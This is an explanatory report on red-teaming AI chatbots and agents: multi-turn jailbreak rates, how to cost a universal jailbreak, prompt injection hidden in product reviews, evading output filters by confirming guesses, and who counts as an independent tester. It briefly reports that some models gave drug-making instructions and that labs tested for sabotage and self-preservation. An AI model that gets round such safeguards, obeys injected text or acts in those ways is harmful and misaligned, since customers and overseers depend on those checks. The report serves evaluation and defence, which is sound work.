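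A defence that works well against single prompts can also fail in conversation. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) examined a version of Llama 3 8B with extra training against attacks. Earlier researchers had reported that various single-turn attacks succeeded against it only 3.8% of the time on average. Automated conversations succeeded 54.2% of the time, only slightly less often than against the ordinary version of the model. The 3.8% came from different tests, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. The comparison with the ordinary model is better evidence because both versions faced the same conversations, 20 for each of ten goals. It suggests that the extra training did little against this kind of attacker, although the automated judge was sometimes wrong and the test covered only ten goals.

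### Extra attempts, feedback and conversation

An attack that succeeds on the fifth message may have worked because of the extra tries, the feedback or the conversation itself. To separate these effects, a tester could pursue the same goals by resampling, by refinement and in a single conversation, using the same number of messages for each. The gain from resampling to refinement would measure the effect of feedback, and the gain from refinement to conversation would measure the effect of the conversation itself. None of the studies above tested all three methods.

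Repeating an attack can greatly raise its success rate, even when the attacker learns nothing between tries. Song and colleagues ran the same scripts once and then up to ten times against each target. On DeepSeek-R1 7B, the share of scripts that succeeded at least once rose from 26.6% to 77.9%, according to one judge. The gap between the two main judges was even larger. The other judge's rate for a single run was 83.3%, but in a human check it had wrongly flagged 60% of harmless replies.

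Zhang and colleagues found a similar benefit from repetition in their common test framework for multi-turn attacks. They compared an attacker that used a prepared list of different strategies with one that kept a single strategy and let its wording vary by chance. After enough complete runs, the two had about the same success rate. A tester who attributes a high success rate to varied strategies may therefore be seeing the effect of repeated runs.

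There is good evidence that feedback helps attackers, but its effect is harder to isolate. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested AI agents in 21 scenarios, such as keeping a secret, in which an attacking model saw each reply and changed its approach. The attacker succeeded 0–1% of the time in the first round and 7.9–16.8% of the time within 15 rounds. Conversation history can't have caused this increase, because the target started afresh every round. Repetition could account for much of it, though, since a 1% chance in each of 15 independent rounds gives a 14% chance of at least one success.

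Zhang and colleagues' framework also suggests that attacks work better when they adapt to the target's replies. Two of its five attack methods write each message after reading the target's last reply, while the other three plan their messages in advance. With equal limits and strict judging, the two adaptive methods took the top two places on all four target models. The methods differ in other ways, but when Zhang and colleagues swapped individual parts between them, the part that writes the messages made the most difference. FAR.AI reports that an expert who learns from results could find about ten times as many broadly effective attacks on some models as its automated search did, though that figure reflects the expert's skill as well as the feedback.

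Researchers disagree most about how much the conversation itself contributes to failures. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* concludes that randomness in the target's replies doesn't explain why models fail more often in dialogue. Part of its evidence is that its attack beats other multi-turn methods that use a similar number of tokens. But that comparison doesn't show how well repeated single prompts would have done with that many tokens.

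Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, took a more direct approach in October. They started with conversations in which an attack had succeeded, deleted the earliest messages from the attacker, and sent the rest unchanged in a new conversation. The target wrote new replies. If *v* is the score the attack originally reached and *v*ₖ is the score from its last *k* messages alone, the effective horizon is

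*H* = min{*k* : *v*ₖ ≥ *v* − *ε*}

where *ε* is a small allowed drop in the score. Dividing *H* by the number of messages in the original attack gives the share of them that was still needed. For attacks of three or more turns, the average was between 0.5 and 0.6. In the largest group, 111 successful five-turn attacks, it was 0.51. Among two-turn attacks, more than half worked again with only the final message.

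So about half the messages in a typical attack were unnecessary once the attacker knew what to send. This supports the view that attackers use conversation largely to search for messages that work. If they used it only for that, the last message alone would usually be enough, but five-turn attacks needed between two and three messages on average. *H* may underestimate the number needed, because each shorter version gives the target another chance to fail at random and *H* records the shortest one that succeeds. Wei and colleagues suggest repeating the replays for a more reliable estimate. They also stress that the attacker may have needed the deleted messages to find the later ones.

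Ha, Kim and colleagues showed in *M2S* that some dialogues keep their effect when condensed into one prompt. A single prompt can therefore reveal some of the weaknesses that people discover through conversation, although someone may need to hold the conversation first.

Extra attempts are the best-supported explanation for much of the gap between single-prompt and multi-turn scores. Feedback probably adds to the gap, since attackers that respond to replies tend to beat those that don't. The conversation itself also has an effect, as the experiment with forged replies showed, but it can help or hinder the attacker. When researchers kept the attack content the same, the effect was small on average but large for particular models. This evidence doesn't support attributing Cisco's 22-point increase for GPT-5.4, or its 55-point increase for Gemini 3 Pro, to conversation alone.

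### Results on models from late 2026

Wei and colleagues also tested newer models on 159 harmful goals. An attacker had five turns for each goal and, if it failed, up to five more in the same conversation. The table shows the share of goals met within five turns and within ten, for two of the attack methods that Zhang and colleagues compared.

| Target | XTeaming, 5 turns | XTeaming, 10 turns | ActorBreaker, 5 turns | ActorBreaker, 10 turns |
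|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 22.0% | 8.2% | 15.1% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 15.1% | 18.2% | 13.2% | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.9% | 34.0% | 11.3% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 54.7% | 26.4% | 46.5% |

Recent models still fail under sustained attack, and doubling the number of turns exposes more failures. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, ActorBreaker met 32 more goals in the extra turns. However, against every model, the attacker did better with a shorter history than with the full record of its failures, which again suggests that a long conversation can work against the attacker.

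Wei and colleagues did not send the same goals as single prompts, so we can't tell from these results whether single-prompt scores would have predicted the order. FAR.AI's leaderboard, published in July 2026, also leaves this open, but it avoids the problem of unequal budgets by measuring what an attacker would have to spend. Its researchers combined known techniques into several hundred thousand prompts and estimated the cost of finding a "universal jailbreak", an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cybersecurity. The cost was as low as $24 for Grok 4.5. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost at more than $14,000. If testers estimated the cost of multi-turn attacks in the same way, readers could compare them directly with single-prompt attacks.

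### How far the rankings agree

Single-prompt scores partly predict how well models resist attacks in conversation. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) scored models on single-prompt and conversational tests and found a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. But some models changed rank considerably. DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third on single prompts to eighth in conversation, while GLM-4-32B rose from sixth to first.

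The same calculation on Cisco's published rates gives a correlation of 0.62 for the eight open-weight models and 0.40 for the nine closed models in the table. A few models account for most of the disagreement between the single-prompt and multi-turn rankings. Leaving out Gemma raises the correlation for the open-weight models to 0.83. Leaving out the three Nova models raises it to 0.89 for the closed models, and the two rankings then differ only in the order of two adjacent pairs. These groups are small, and nobody could have known in advance which models to leave out, so a buyer can't rely on the higher figures.

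A ranking can also hide which kinds of failure a model is prone to. *SafeTutors* (2026) studied AI tutors rather than deliberate attacks. Average rates of harm were 6 to 11 points higher in conversation than in single replies, depending on the school subject. But the rate of what the paper calls informational harm fell from 60.5% in single replies to 11.9% in conversation. In the category covering the relationship between tutor and pupil, every model's rate was at most 29% in single replies and at least 50% in conversation.

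Multi-turn averages have the same weakness. In a conference version of their results, Jain and colleagues report similar overall failure rates for Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%). But in one scenario, Opus failed 60% of the time and GPT-5.4 failed 7% of the time. Across all 21 scenarios, agreement between the rankings was 0.21, where 1 means the same order in every scenario.

For the shop, a poor single-prompt score is a reason for caution, though it can be misleading, as it was for Nova 2 Lite. A good score is less informative. At least seven of the closed models Cisco tested failed fewer than 5% of single prompts but had failure rates of 11% to 25% under multi-turn attack. The shop can use published scores to draw up a shortlist, but should then test each model against the attacks that matter to it, such as attempts to get the staff discount code. If it also sends the same number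 of messages in fresh chats, it will learn whether a customer gains more by continuing a conversation or by starting again.

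## Testing the model and testing the deployed product

Cisco attacked bare models, but the shop's customers will use an assistant that combines a particular model version with a system prompt, filters, tools such as a stock search, any memory of earlier chats, account monitoring and a chat window. These parts form a configuration, and a test result applies to the specific configuration tested.

### How each part can change the result

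A result for the bare model can be too pessimistic or too optimistic about the product.

| Part | Bare-model result is too pessimistic if | Bare-model result is too optimistic if |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The product uses a newer, more resistant version | The product sends some customers to a cheaper, weaker version |
| System prompt | It forbids what the tester asked for | It contains a secret, or tells the model to please customers |
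| Filters | They block harmful replies | They also block honest customers |
| Tools | Search supplies current facts | Search brings in false or hostile text, or a tool can spend money |
| Memory | It keeps a warning sign from an earlier chat | It keeps a customer's false claim to be on the staff |
| Account monitoring | It suspends the attacker partway through | It also suspends honest customers |
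| Interface | The website adds links to official sources | The website accepts uploads that the test left out |

Filters and monitoring rarely make an attack easier, but they block some honest customers, and a test made up only of attacks doesn't measure this.

The effect of a filter also depends on what the attacker does about it:

P(product fails) = P(model fails) × P(filter misses the reply | model fails)

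Suppose the shop's model gives away the staff code in 10% of attacked conversations, and the filter catches 90% of replies that print the code. If every leak prints the code, the product fails in 1% of attacked conversations. If half the leaks only confirm a customer's guess, which the filter can't detect, the product fails in 5.5%. Attackers who learn about the filter will switch to guessing, and the failure rate will rise towards 10%. Testers who measure the catch rate only on leaks obtained by people who didn't know about the filter will therefore overestimate the protection.

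An API setting can change the system being tested without the tester noticing. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026), a benchmark of tax and benefit calculations, required models to answer through a forced tool call, which switched off extended thinking in three Claude models. PolicyEngine found the problem and reran them. The same mistake in a safety test could be serious, because Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate under multi-turn attack was 45 points higher with its reasoning turned off.

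Developers' own scores can also leave out parts of the product. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately to 100% and 99.8% of 600 prompts, half harmful and half legitimate. In simulated multi-turn conversations about influence operations, which use fake personas and similar means to manipulate opinion, the rates were 94% and 90%. The two tests used different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of adding turns. Anthropic said that deployed models have extra monitoring and a system prompt to reduce the risk further, but gave no rate for the complete product.

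Anthropic also tested whether models could run an influence campaign on their own. With safeguards and training in place, its latest models refused nearly every task, though this result doesn't show how well they would resist someone who kept trying. Without the safeguards, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks, which shows what an attacker might gain by defeating the protection.

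### The test of seven election chatbots

A public dispute over configurations arose just before the US elections of November 2026. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, had commissioned a study of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features. The researchers asked each product common questions about 63 close races, copied word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. They had analysed 151,872 answers by late October (Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, 2026).

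In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or misstated a fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers contained such errors, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Most of this work measured accuracy on ordinary questions, so it wasn't red-teaming, but the argument that followed applies equally to adversarial tests.

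NPR, the US public radio network, covered the findings on 2 November in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the research used an API, the interface for programmers. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them similar. Both statements appear in *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of the NPR story.

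Meta had raised a similar objection in 2024. That January, about 50 experts tested five models through developer interfaces and rated half the answers inaccurate. The organisers acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that these interfaces don't always give the same answers as the web chatbots, but said that other services are built on them. Meta told Quartz that the study had "analyzed the wrong Meta product", because Llama 2 was a model for developers. A Meta spokesman quoted in Proof News' *Leading AI Companies Fail to Address Problems With Inaccurate Election Information* said that when the testers gave the same prompts to Meta AI, the consumer product, it directed them to authoritative information.

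### What each side would need to show

Anthropic's reported reply in 2026 raised a possibility but gave no comparison to support it. To support it, the company would need to name the inactive safeguards and show that they change answers about voting. Several of the safeguards it described in April probably don't. A system prompt that requires political neutrality doesn't correct a wrong registration deadline, and neither does a classifier that looks for misuse. The election banner on Claude.ai sends people to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voter guide, where some voters would find the right date, but Claude's answer would still contain the wrong one.

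Web search is more likely to matter. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time when asked about the midterms, and Sonnet 4.6 searched 95% of the time. Anthropic concluded that users were "consistently routed to up-to-date information", but the test doesn't show this, because a search can return an old page and the model can misread a new one. The nonprofit's researchers collected the chatbots' citations along with their answers, which suggests that Claude had search for at least some of the questions. The most convincing reply would be an error rate for the same questions, asked on Claude.ai in the same week.

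The nonprofit would need to publish its internal comparison, including the dates, model versions, search settings and number of questions. Calling the results "comparable" means little without the number of questions. Suppose Claude's true error rate is one in three through both interfaces, and the testers ask 100 separate questions through each. The 95% margin of error on the difference is 13 points, so the test could miss a sizeable real difference. With 1,000 questions each, the margin falls to about 4 points. It would usually also help to ask the same questions through both interfaces and to use graders who don't know which interface an answer came from.

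The ranking of the chatbots needs a separate check. If the testers reached Claude through its API and another chatbot through its website, they were comparing part of one product with the whole of another. Claude's rank could then be wrong even if its measured error rate was accurate.

On the public evidence, the one-in-three figure is a reasonable warning about Claude in October, since the testers at least compared the two interfaces. It is a poorer guide to Claude on election day, because the products were changing. On 20 October, OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works was live in ChatGPT. Claude was due to start answering questions about polling places and identification later that month, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026). An October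 sample could therefore include answers from before and after such a change. There is some reason to expect these features to help, since the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes research in which standard models were poor fact-checkers but did better with a curated database.

NPR also ran a small multi-turn test. Its reporters posed as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter in New York and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first, so a single-turn test would have passed them all. After two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini gave the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates, while none recommended candidates to the independent.

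Anthropic answered that Claude's lists responded to criteria in the prompts, in effect saying that the judge's rule was wrong. It had also updated Claude's default instructions on Claude.ai, so repeating the test would measure a different configuration. Finally, it said that people rarely make such requests. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that requests for whom or what to vote for appeared in about 0.01% of US conversations, while elections or voting came up in 0.51%.

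Those shares were out of date by election day. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai were by then about elections or voting, and that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding in lower-profile contests such as judicial races. External testers can show that a failure is possible, but only the developer has the conversations needed to count the users exposed to it.

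### How long safeguards hold against experts

Another measure of a protected system is how long experts take to break it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarises two years of government tests on more than 30 AI systems. For certain kinds of malicious request, one model took 40 times as much expert effort to break as another released six months earlier. Computer Weekly reports that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

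This is a large improvement, but the 40-fold figure compares only two models on selected kinds of request. The institute found that the strength of safeguards still varied between models, and it found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

The hours measure the effort needed to find an attack. Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, other people may be able to use it in minutes, so the harm also depends on how soon the developer notices and blocks it. Account monitoring can help a lot with this, even if it did nothing to slow the first attacker. To measure how much it helps, a tester would have to keep using a successful attack and record when the developer stops it. The tester would need the developer's agreement to avoid being banned.

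Developers can also invite many people to attack a system at once, as Anthropic did in 2025 with a bounty and a public challenge on its classifiers. The total hours spent can be misleading, because 1,000 people who each give up after six minutes contribute the same 100 hours as ten experts who each work for ten hours. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by counting serious weaknesses per query in Anthropic's filters. This measures how hard a weakness was to find, but not the chance that a particular attacker will succeed, because one weakness may be enough.

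### When the target is an agent

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with tools, so its failures can be actions as well as words. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), guidance from Singapore's AI safety institute, uses customer service as an example. A chatbot might invent a refund policy, whereas an agent might pay the wrong refund.

The judge then has to examine more than the conversation. If the shop's assistant can issue refunds, the tester should check the payment records, because the assistant may report a refund it never made or make one it doesn't mention. Singapore AISI recommends comparing what an agent did with what it claims to have done. For a fixed procedure, the judge can also check that the agent took the right steps in the right order. For an open-ended task, the judge should instead check the final state, such as whether the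 right file changed, because checking the steps would fail an agent that reached the correct result another way.

An agent may work for hours on a single instruction, so a limit of five turns is a poor measure of the test's size. The tester should also report the number of actions and the running time. Small risks add up over a long session. If each action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, independently of the others, a session with 200 actions has an 18% chance of at least one harmful action.

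The attacker may also be someone other than the user. Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant to summarise product reviews, and one review contains an instruction addressed to the assistant. In the earlier notation, the attacker has written part of the history *h* without sending the target a message. The customer is innocent, so a filter that checks only for malicious users would miss the attack. The tester therefore must play both an ordinary customer and an outsider who controls a document or web page. The outsider may never see the assistant's replies and can learn only from its actions, such as whether a refund arrives. The attacker adapts between sessions, so this kind of attack is closer to refinement than to conversation.

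People outside the developers have attacked AI agents on a large scale, in a 2025 public competition run with Gray Swan, an AI security company. The total number of successful attacks in such a competition is hard to interpret unless the organisers also report what the agents did, because revealing a delivery date and emptying an account can each count as one policy violation.

Tests of agents need a contained environment, or sandbox, so that an agent that fails doesn't pay real refunds or email real customers. Singapore AISI also wants the environment to reproduce the product's tools, memory, filters and connections faithfully. The two aims can conflict. A simulated payment system that always responds correctly is safe to attack, but it won't show what the agent does when the real one goes offline or returns garbled data. The tester can simulate those faults. The environment also has to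 return to its starting state after each run, or refunds from one run will affect the next.

The software around the model affects what an agent can do as well as what it will refuse. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, the UK AI Security Institute found that in late 2024 the best outside software raised the average success rate by almost 40% compared with a basic setup. A tester who builds a crude agent may conclude that a model is harmless when it only lacked good tools. Testers can also overestimate the risk by giving the model tools that the real product doesn't have.

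Testers have less shared guidance for agents than for models. In 2026 an international network of government institutes completed its first best-practice document for third-party evaluators. The document covers choosing benchmarks, keeping settings and scoring comparable, and drawing out a model's full abilities. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network will pay particular attention to agents in its next round of work.

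### How often to retest

A developer can change a model or its instructions overnight without announcing it, which can make a test result out of date. Suppose the shop's assistant changes at random times, once every two weeks on average. The chance that it hasn't changed *t* weeks after a test is e^(−*t*/2), which is 61% after one week and 14% after four. Many changes will be harmless, but the shop can't know which ones without testing.

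Repeating a full red-teaming exercise after every change would be too expensive, so the shop could vary the size of the test. After a small change, such as a new sentence in the system prompt, it could rerun 60 conversations that cover its most important goals. If none fails and the trials are independent, a failure rate above 5% is unlikely. The shop should run a full adaptive test after adding a tool or switching to a new model version, because either can create weaknesses that the old conversations don't test. It should also repeat the small test on a fixed schedule, in case the model's supplier changes something without telling the shop.

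Singapore AISI recommends that developers fix every failure that is unacceptable however well the system performs overall, and retest until it no longer occurs. It also advises them to use the results of pre-release tests to decide how often to reassess the product and which events should prompt an earlier check.

A retest shows whether a result has changed, but not necessarily why. In 2024, Anthropic illustrated an improvement to Claude's system prompt with answers from before and after the change. The first came from Claude Opus and the second from a newer version of Sonnet 3.5, so the difference could be due to the model. Running the old and new system prompts on the same model would isolate the prompt's effect.

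Results from different testers are even harder to compare over time. In September 2026, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported a study in which nearly a third of voting answers from Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were incomplete or outdated. The 13.9% figure from October came from a different study, which covered seven products and counted inaccurate or outdated answers, so it doesn't show that chatbots had improved.

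Outsiders can make retesting worthwhile by returning to the same subject. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation, tested chatbots on elections in 2023 and again in 2024. *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* reports that the organisation's work substantially improved the reliability of Microsoft Copilot's safeguards against election misinformation in German. Limited access to data restricted AlgorithmWatch's research on other chatbots.

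When a product matters most on a fixed date, it has to be tested early enough to leave time for a repair and another test. Innovating for the Public Good published its October findings eight days before the election. The plan was to keep collecting answers through election day, but anything found in the final week would have reached the developers too late to help most voters.

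## Who tests, and what makes a tester independent

Developers run most of the safety tests they publish. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them, and 68% were the developer's own. Using external testers doesn't guarantee independence, because some of those in the system cards received money from the companies whose models they helped evaluate.

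### Kinds of tester

In-house teams know the system best. They can test a model during training, read its logs, switch off its safeguards and ask a colleague to fix what they find. They also work for a company that wants to release the model. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on developers' safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a model early to meet a deadline.

Hired specialists supply skills or time that the developer lacks. A chemist can judge whether the instructions in a reply about explosives would work, and a firm such as Scale AI can provide experienced attackers. The developer usually hires them under a confidential contract and may not name them in its system card.

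Government institutes can test for dangers that involve classified knowledge, which a private company may not have. The UK's institute (UK AISI) has been building its team since November 2023, and its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of AI safety. It belongs to a network of nine countries and the European Union, whose members include Kenya, Japan and the United States, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments could do most of this work, because they struggle to hire enough experts and to keep up with the industry.

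Nonprofit evaluators often specialise. METR, for example, studies what models can do autonomously. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations METR ran in partnership with developers, including one of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR also reviews developers' own risk assessments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) described the risk of Anthropic's deployed models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published METR's review of that report alongside an internal one.

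Professional auditors can check whether a company follows its own rules, which testers cannot learn by chatting with its product. Auditors have experience handling confidential records, but they may need to bring in specialists to attack a model.

Public competitions attract people with many backgrounds, though their effort is uneven. Uninvited researchers choose their own questions and don't need permission to publish. AlgorithmWatch and the GAO investigators who covertly tested four chatbots worked this way. Uninvited researchers can normally test only the public product after its release, and the developer may suspend their accounts.

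Some programmes combine several of these groups. In July 2026, Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance, which works with universities, researchers and regional experts to identify emerging risks and improve security testing (Siva Kumar, 2026, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*). A regional expert may recognise a coded insult or a local fraud that a team in the United States would miss. This is a good reason to include them, but their independence depends on the terms they work under. A university partner is much more independent if it can publish without Microsoft's approval.

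### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

A rival developer has much of the expertise of an in-house team but did not build the product. In early summer 2025, OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. The companies published their findings simultaneously that August.

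Anthropic and OpenAI ran the tests through developer APIs, with some safety filters relaxed so they wouldn't interfere. The scenarios simulated misuse, sycophancy, sabotage and self-preservation. ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* notes that the companies weren't trying to recreate real use. Anthropic wanted to know the most concerning actions the models might attempt if given the chance. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often ChatGPT or Claude misbehaved with ordinary customers.

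None of the models seemed seriously misaligned, but they clearly differed. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 was the most robust of OpenAI's models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with misuse more often, sometimes giving detailed instructions for making drugs. VentureBeat instead groups o4-mini with the models that resisted jailbreaks. Both accounts could be right, because a model can resist tricks meant to get past a refusal and still fail to refuse some plainly worded requests.

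The arrangement gave each company mixed incentives. Finding faults in a competitor's product can win customers, so each had a reason to look hard. But each also knew that the other was testing its models in return, which was a reason to be polite, and both would suffer if the public lost confidence in AI. Publishing simultaneously helped, because neither could soften its report after reading the other's.

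The findings came too late for anyone choosing a new model, because OpenAI had already released GPT-5, which it said was substantially better at resisting misuse. The exercise still shows that competitors can agree to test each other and publish criticism.

### Six questions about independence

"Independent" usually means the tester doesn't work for the developer. This definition leaves open at least six questions about who has power over the work.

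A developer that can choose its testers will tend to prefer those who have been agreeable before. Brundage and colleagues note that letting companies select their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* criticizes AI safety claims for relying entirely on tests by companies or by vendors they select. This overlooks researchers who test without being invited, but it fairly describes most testing before release.

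A tester whose fee depends on a good result has an obvious conflict of interest, but a fixed fee can also influence a tester who hopes for more work. Suppose a harsh report lowers the chance of winning another $500,000 contract from 90% to 50%. The report then costs the tester an average of $200,000, which is 1% of annual revenue for a firm that earns $20 million and 20% for one that earns $1 million. Auditing rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues suspect that AI auditors may need a higher limit because there are so few leading developers.

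A tester's independence depends partly on who sets the scope. If a shop asks a tester to check only whether its assistant prints a discount code, the tester will never report that the assistant confirms customers' guesses at the code. Testers need the freedom to choose their methods and follow up on unexpected results.

The developer nearly always controls testers' access to the system, since it runs the servers. It can withhold a model version, limit the number of messages or supply a configuration that customers never use.

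A tester's independence depends partly on who decides whether its reports are published. A developer with a veto can publish the favourable reports and withhold the others, which will make the product look safer than it is even if every published report is honest.

A tester whose access the developer can withdraw at any time may avoid the subjects most likely to cause offence, even if the developer never makes a threat.

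These questions help most when a testing arrangement looks independent in one respect and dependent in another. The table gives plausible terms for three hypothetical tests of the model behind the shop's assistant.

| Question | Unpaid tester, redacted report | Paid tester, free to publish | Investor's red team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tester? | Developer | Developer | Investor |
| Who pays? | The tester's university | Developer, with a fixed fee | Investor |
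| Who sets the scope? | Tester | Tester | Investor |
| Who controls access? | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Who decides on publication? | Developer | Tester | Investor and developer |
| Who can end the work? | Developer | Developer, but it still owes the fee | Investor or developer |

An unpaid tester has no financial reason to please the developer, but the public sees only what the developer leaves in the report. How much this matters depends on what the developer may redact. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators a place inside the company and the right to publish. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

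Two critics quoted in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* think this is too weak. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks a developer that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, expects commercial and political considerations to decide what gets removed. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) also questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight.

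Chiodo's position is too strict for red-teaming, because a complete report may contain a working attack that nobody has fixed yet. A better rule would let the tester state publicly whether the redactions change the overall conclusion, and send disputes to an arbitrator. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar rule, under which the company could publish a summary only with the auditor's statement that it is fair, and its board would receive the full report.

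A paid tester that publishes its evidence is probably more independent than an unpaid tester whose report is redacted. The fee gives the developer influence, but readers know about it and can check the evidence. Readers of a redacted report can't allow for the developer's influence in the same way, because they don't know what is missing. The paid tester's hope of future work remains a problem, particularly if the developer is its largest client.

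The investor's red team is harder to classify because its incentives change once the investor buys shares. Before the purchase, the investor wants to know about every serious fault, since faults can justify a lower price or walking away. Afterward, bad publicity reduces the value of the shares. Brundage and colleagues would bar a lead auditor from directly owning shares in the company under audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Under that rule, a red team with a share in the investment couldn't lead a public audit. Its report may still be an excellent guide for the investor, but the shop won't see it because it is private.

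### The argument for outside testing

The case for bringing in outsiders has three premises:

1. Developers have reasons to find fewer problems than exist.
2. Outsiders bring knowledge and methods that developers lack.
3. People who rely on AI systems need evidence from a source they can trust, and a developer's account of its own product isn't enough.

If these are true, outsiders should do at least some of the testing. Each premise faces a serious objection.

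A developer testing its own system can find too few failures without lying. It can count failures per message when a count per conversation or per goal would be higher, or choose short conversations, easy goals or a lenient judge. When companies certify themselves, commercial pressure can override safety concerns, as it did in the Boeing 737 MAX disasters that Brundage and colleagues cite.

Insiders know the system best, so for many faults even a biased insider may find more than a neutral outsider. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most outside evaluators haven't had access to developers' live internal systems, and neutrality doesn't make up for that. But the case for independent testing doesn't require outsiders to replace in-house teams. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, describes outside assessments as a complement to internal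 work.

Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that evaluation organisations are under pressure to produce dramatic findings, because these appeal to the media, founders and people on social media. An external test may therefore exaggerate a risk, just as a developer's own test may understate it. Readers can check for both kinds of bias if testers publish the number of attempts, the judge used and the transcripts, though some transcripts are too dangerous to publish.

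Even a weaker outside team can add a lot if it tests differently. Suppose the in-house team finds 70% of a system's weaknesses and an outside team finds 40%. If the two searches are independent, together they find 1 − (0.3 × 0.6), or 82%. If the outside team reruns the developer's prompts, the combined figure may stay at 70%.

The overlap between the teams can also help to estimate how many weaknesses both have missed. If one team finds *a* weaknesses, the other finds *b*, and *c* are common to both, the estimated total is

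*N* = *ab* / *c*

If the developer's team finds 20 weaknesses, outside testers find 12, and 8 of these are the same, the estimated total, *N*, is 30. The teams have found 24 between them, so about six probably remain. Some weaknesses are easy for everyone to find, which increases the overlap and makes this estimate too low. The method also fails if the developer tells the outsiders in advance what its own team found.

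Outsiders given the access they need might leak trade secrets, model weights or unfixed attacks. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes this tension between external evaluation and protecting proprietary systems. Developers can reduce the risk by matching the access to the question. A tester checking whether customers can extract the staff code needs only a chat window, while one checking the developer's training records may have to work in its offices on a monitored computer. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers under similar controls.

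The need for a trusted source is the hardest of the three premises to satisfy. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that Rumman Chowdhury argued at a Stanford workshop that outside evaluators can bring more depth, breadth and independence to their assessments. But a brief, shallow review may increase trust without making the system safer. Enron and Wirecard both had outside auditors before they collapsed in accounting scandals. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors, though Desai's firm sells AI assurance and might gain from stricter accreditation.

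A superficial review can be worse than none if a buyer stops looking because of it. The best available remedy is for reviewers to state exactly what they checked and how confident they are. This helps readers who know what the terms mean but does little for a customer who sees only the words "independently tested".

### What outsiders have found and missed

Scale AI's human attackers found weaknesses in the Cygnet defence that its developers' automated attacks had missed. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers at the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety issues before release, which developers then addressed. The developers' own teams had missed these issues or given them too little weight. Public accounts of such fixes usually come from the institutes and developers involved, so outsiders can't easily judge how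 serious the faults were.

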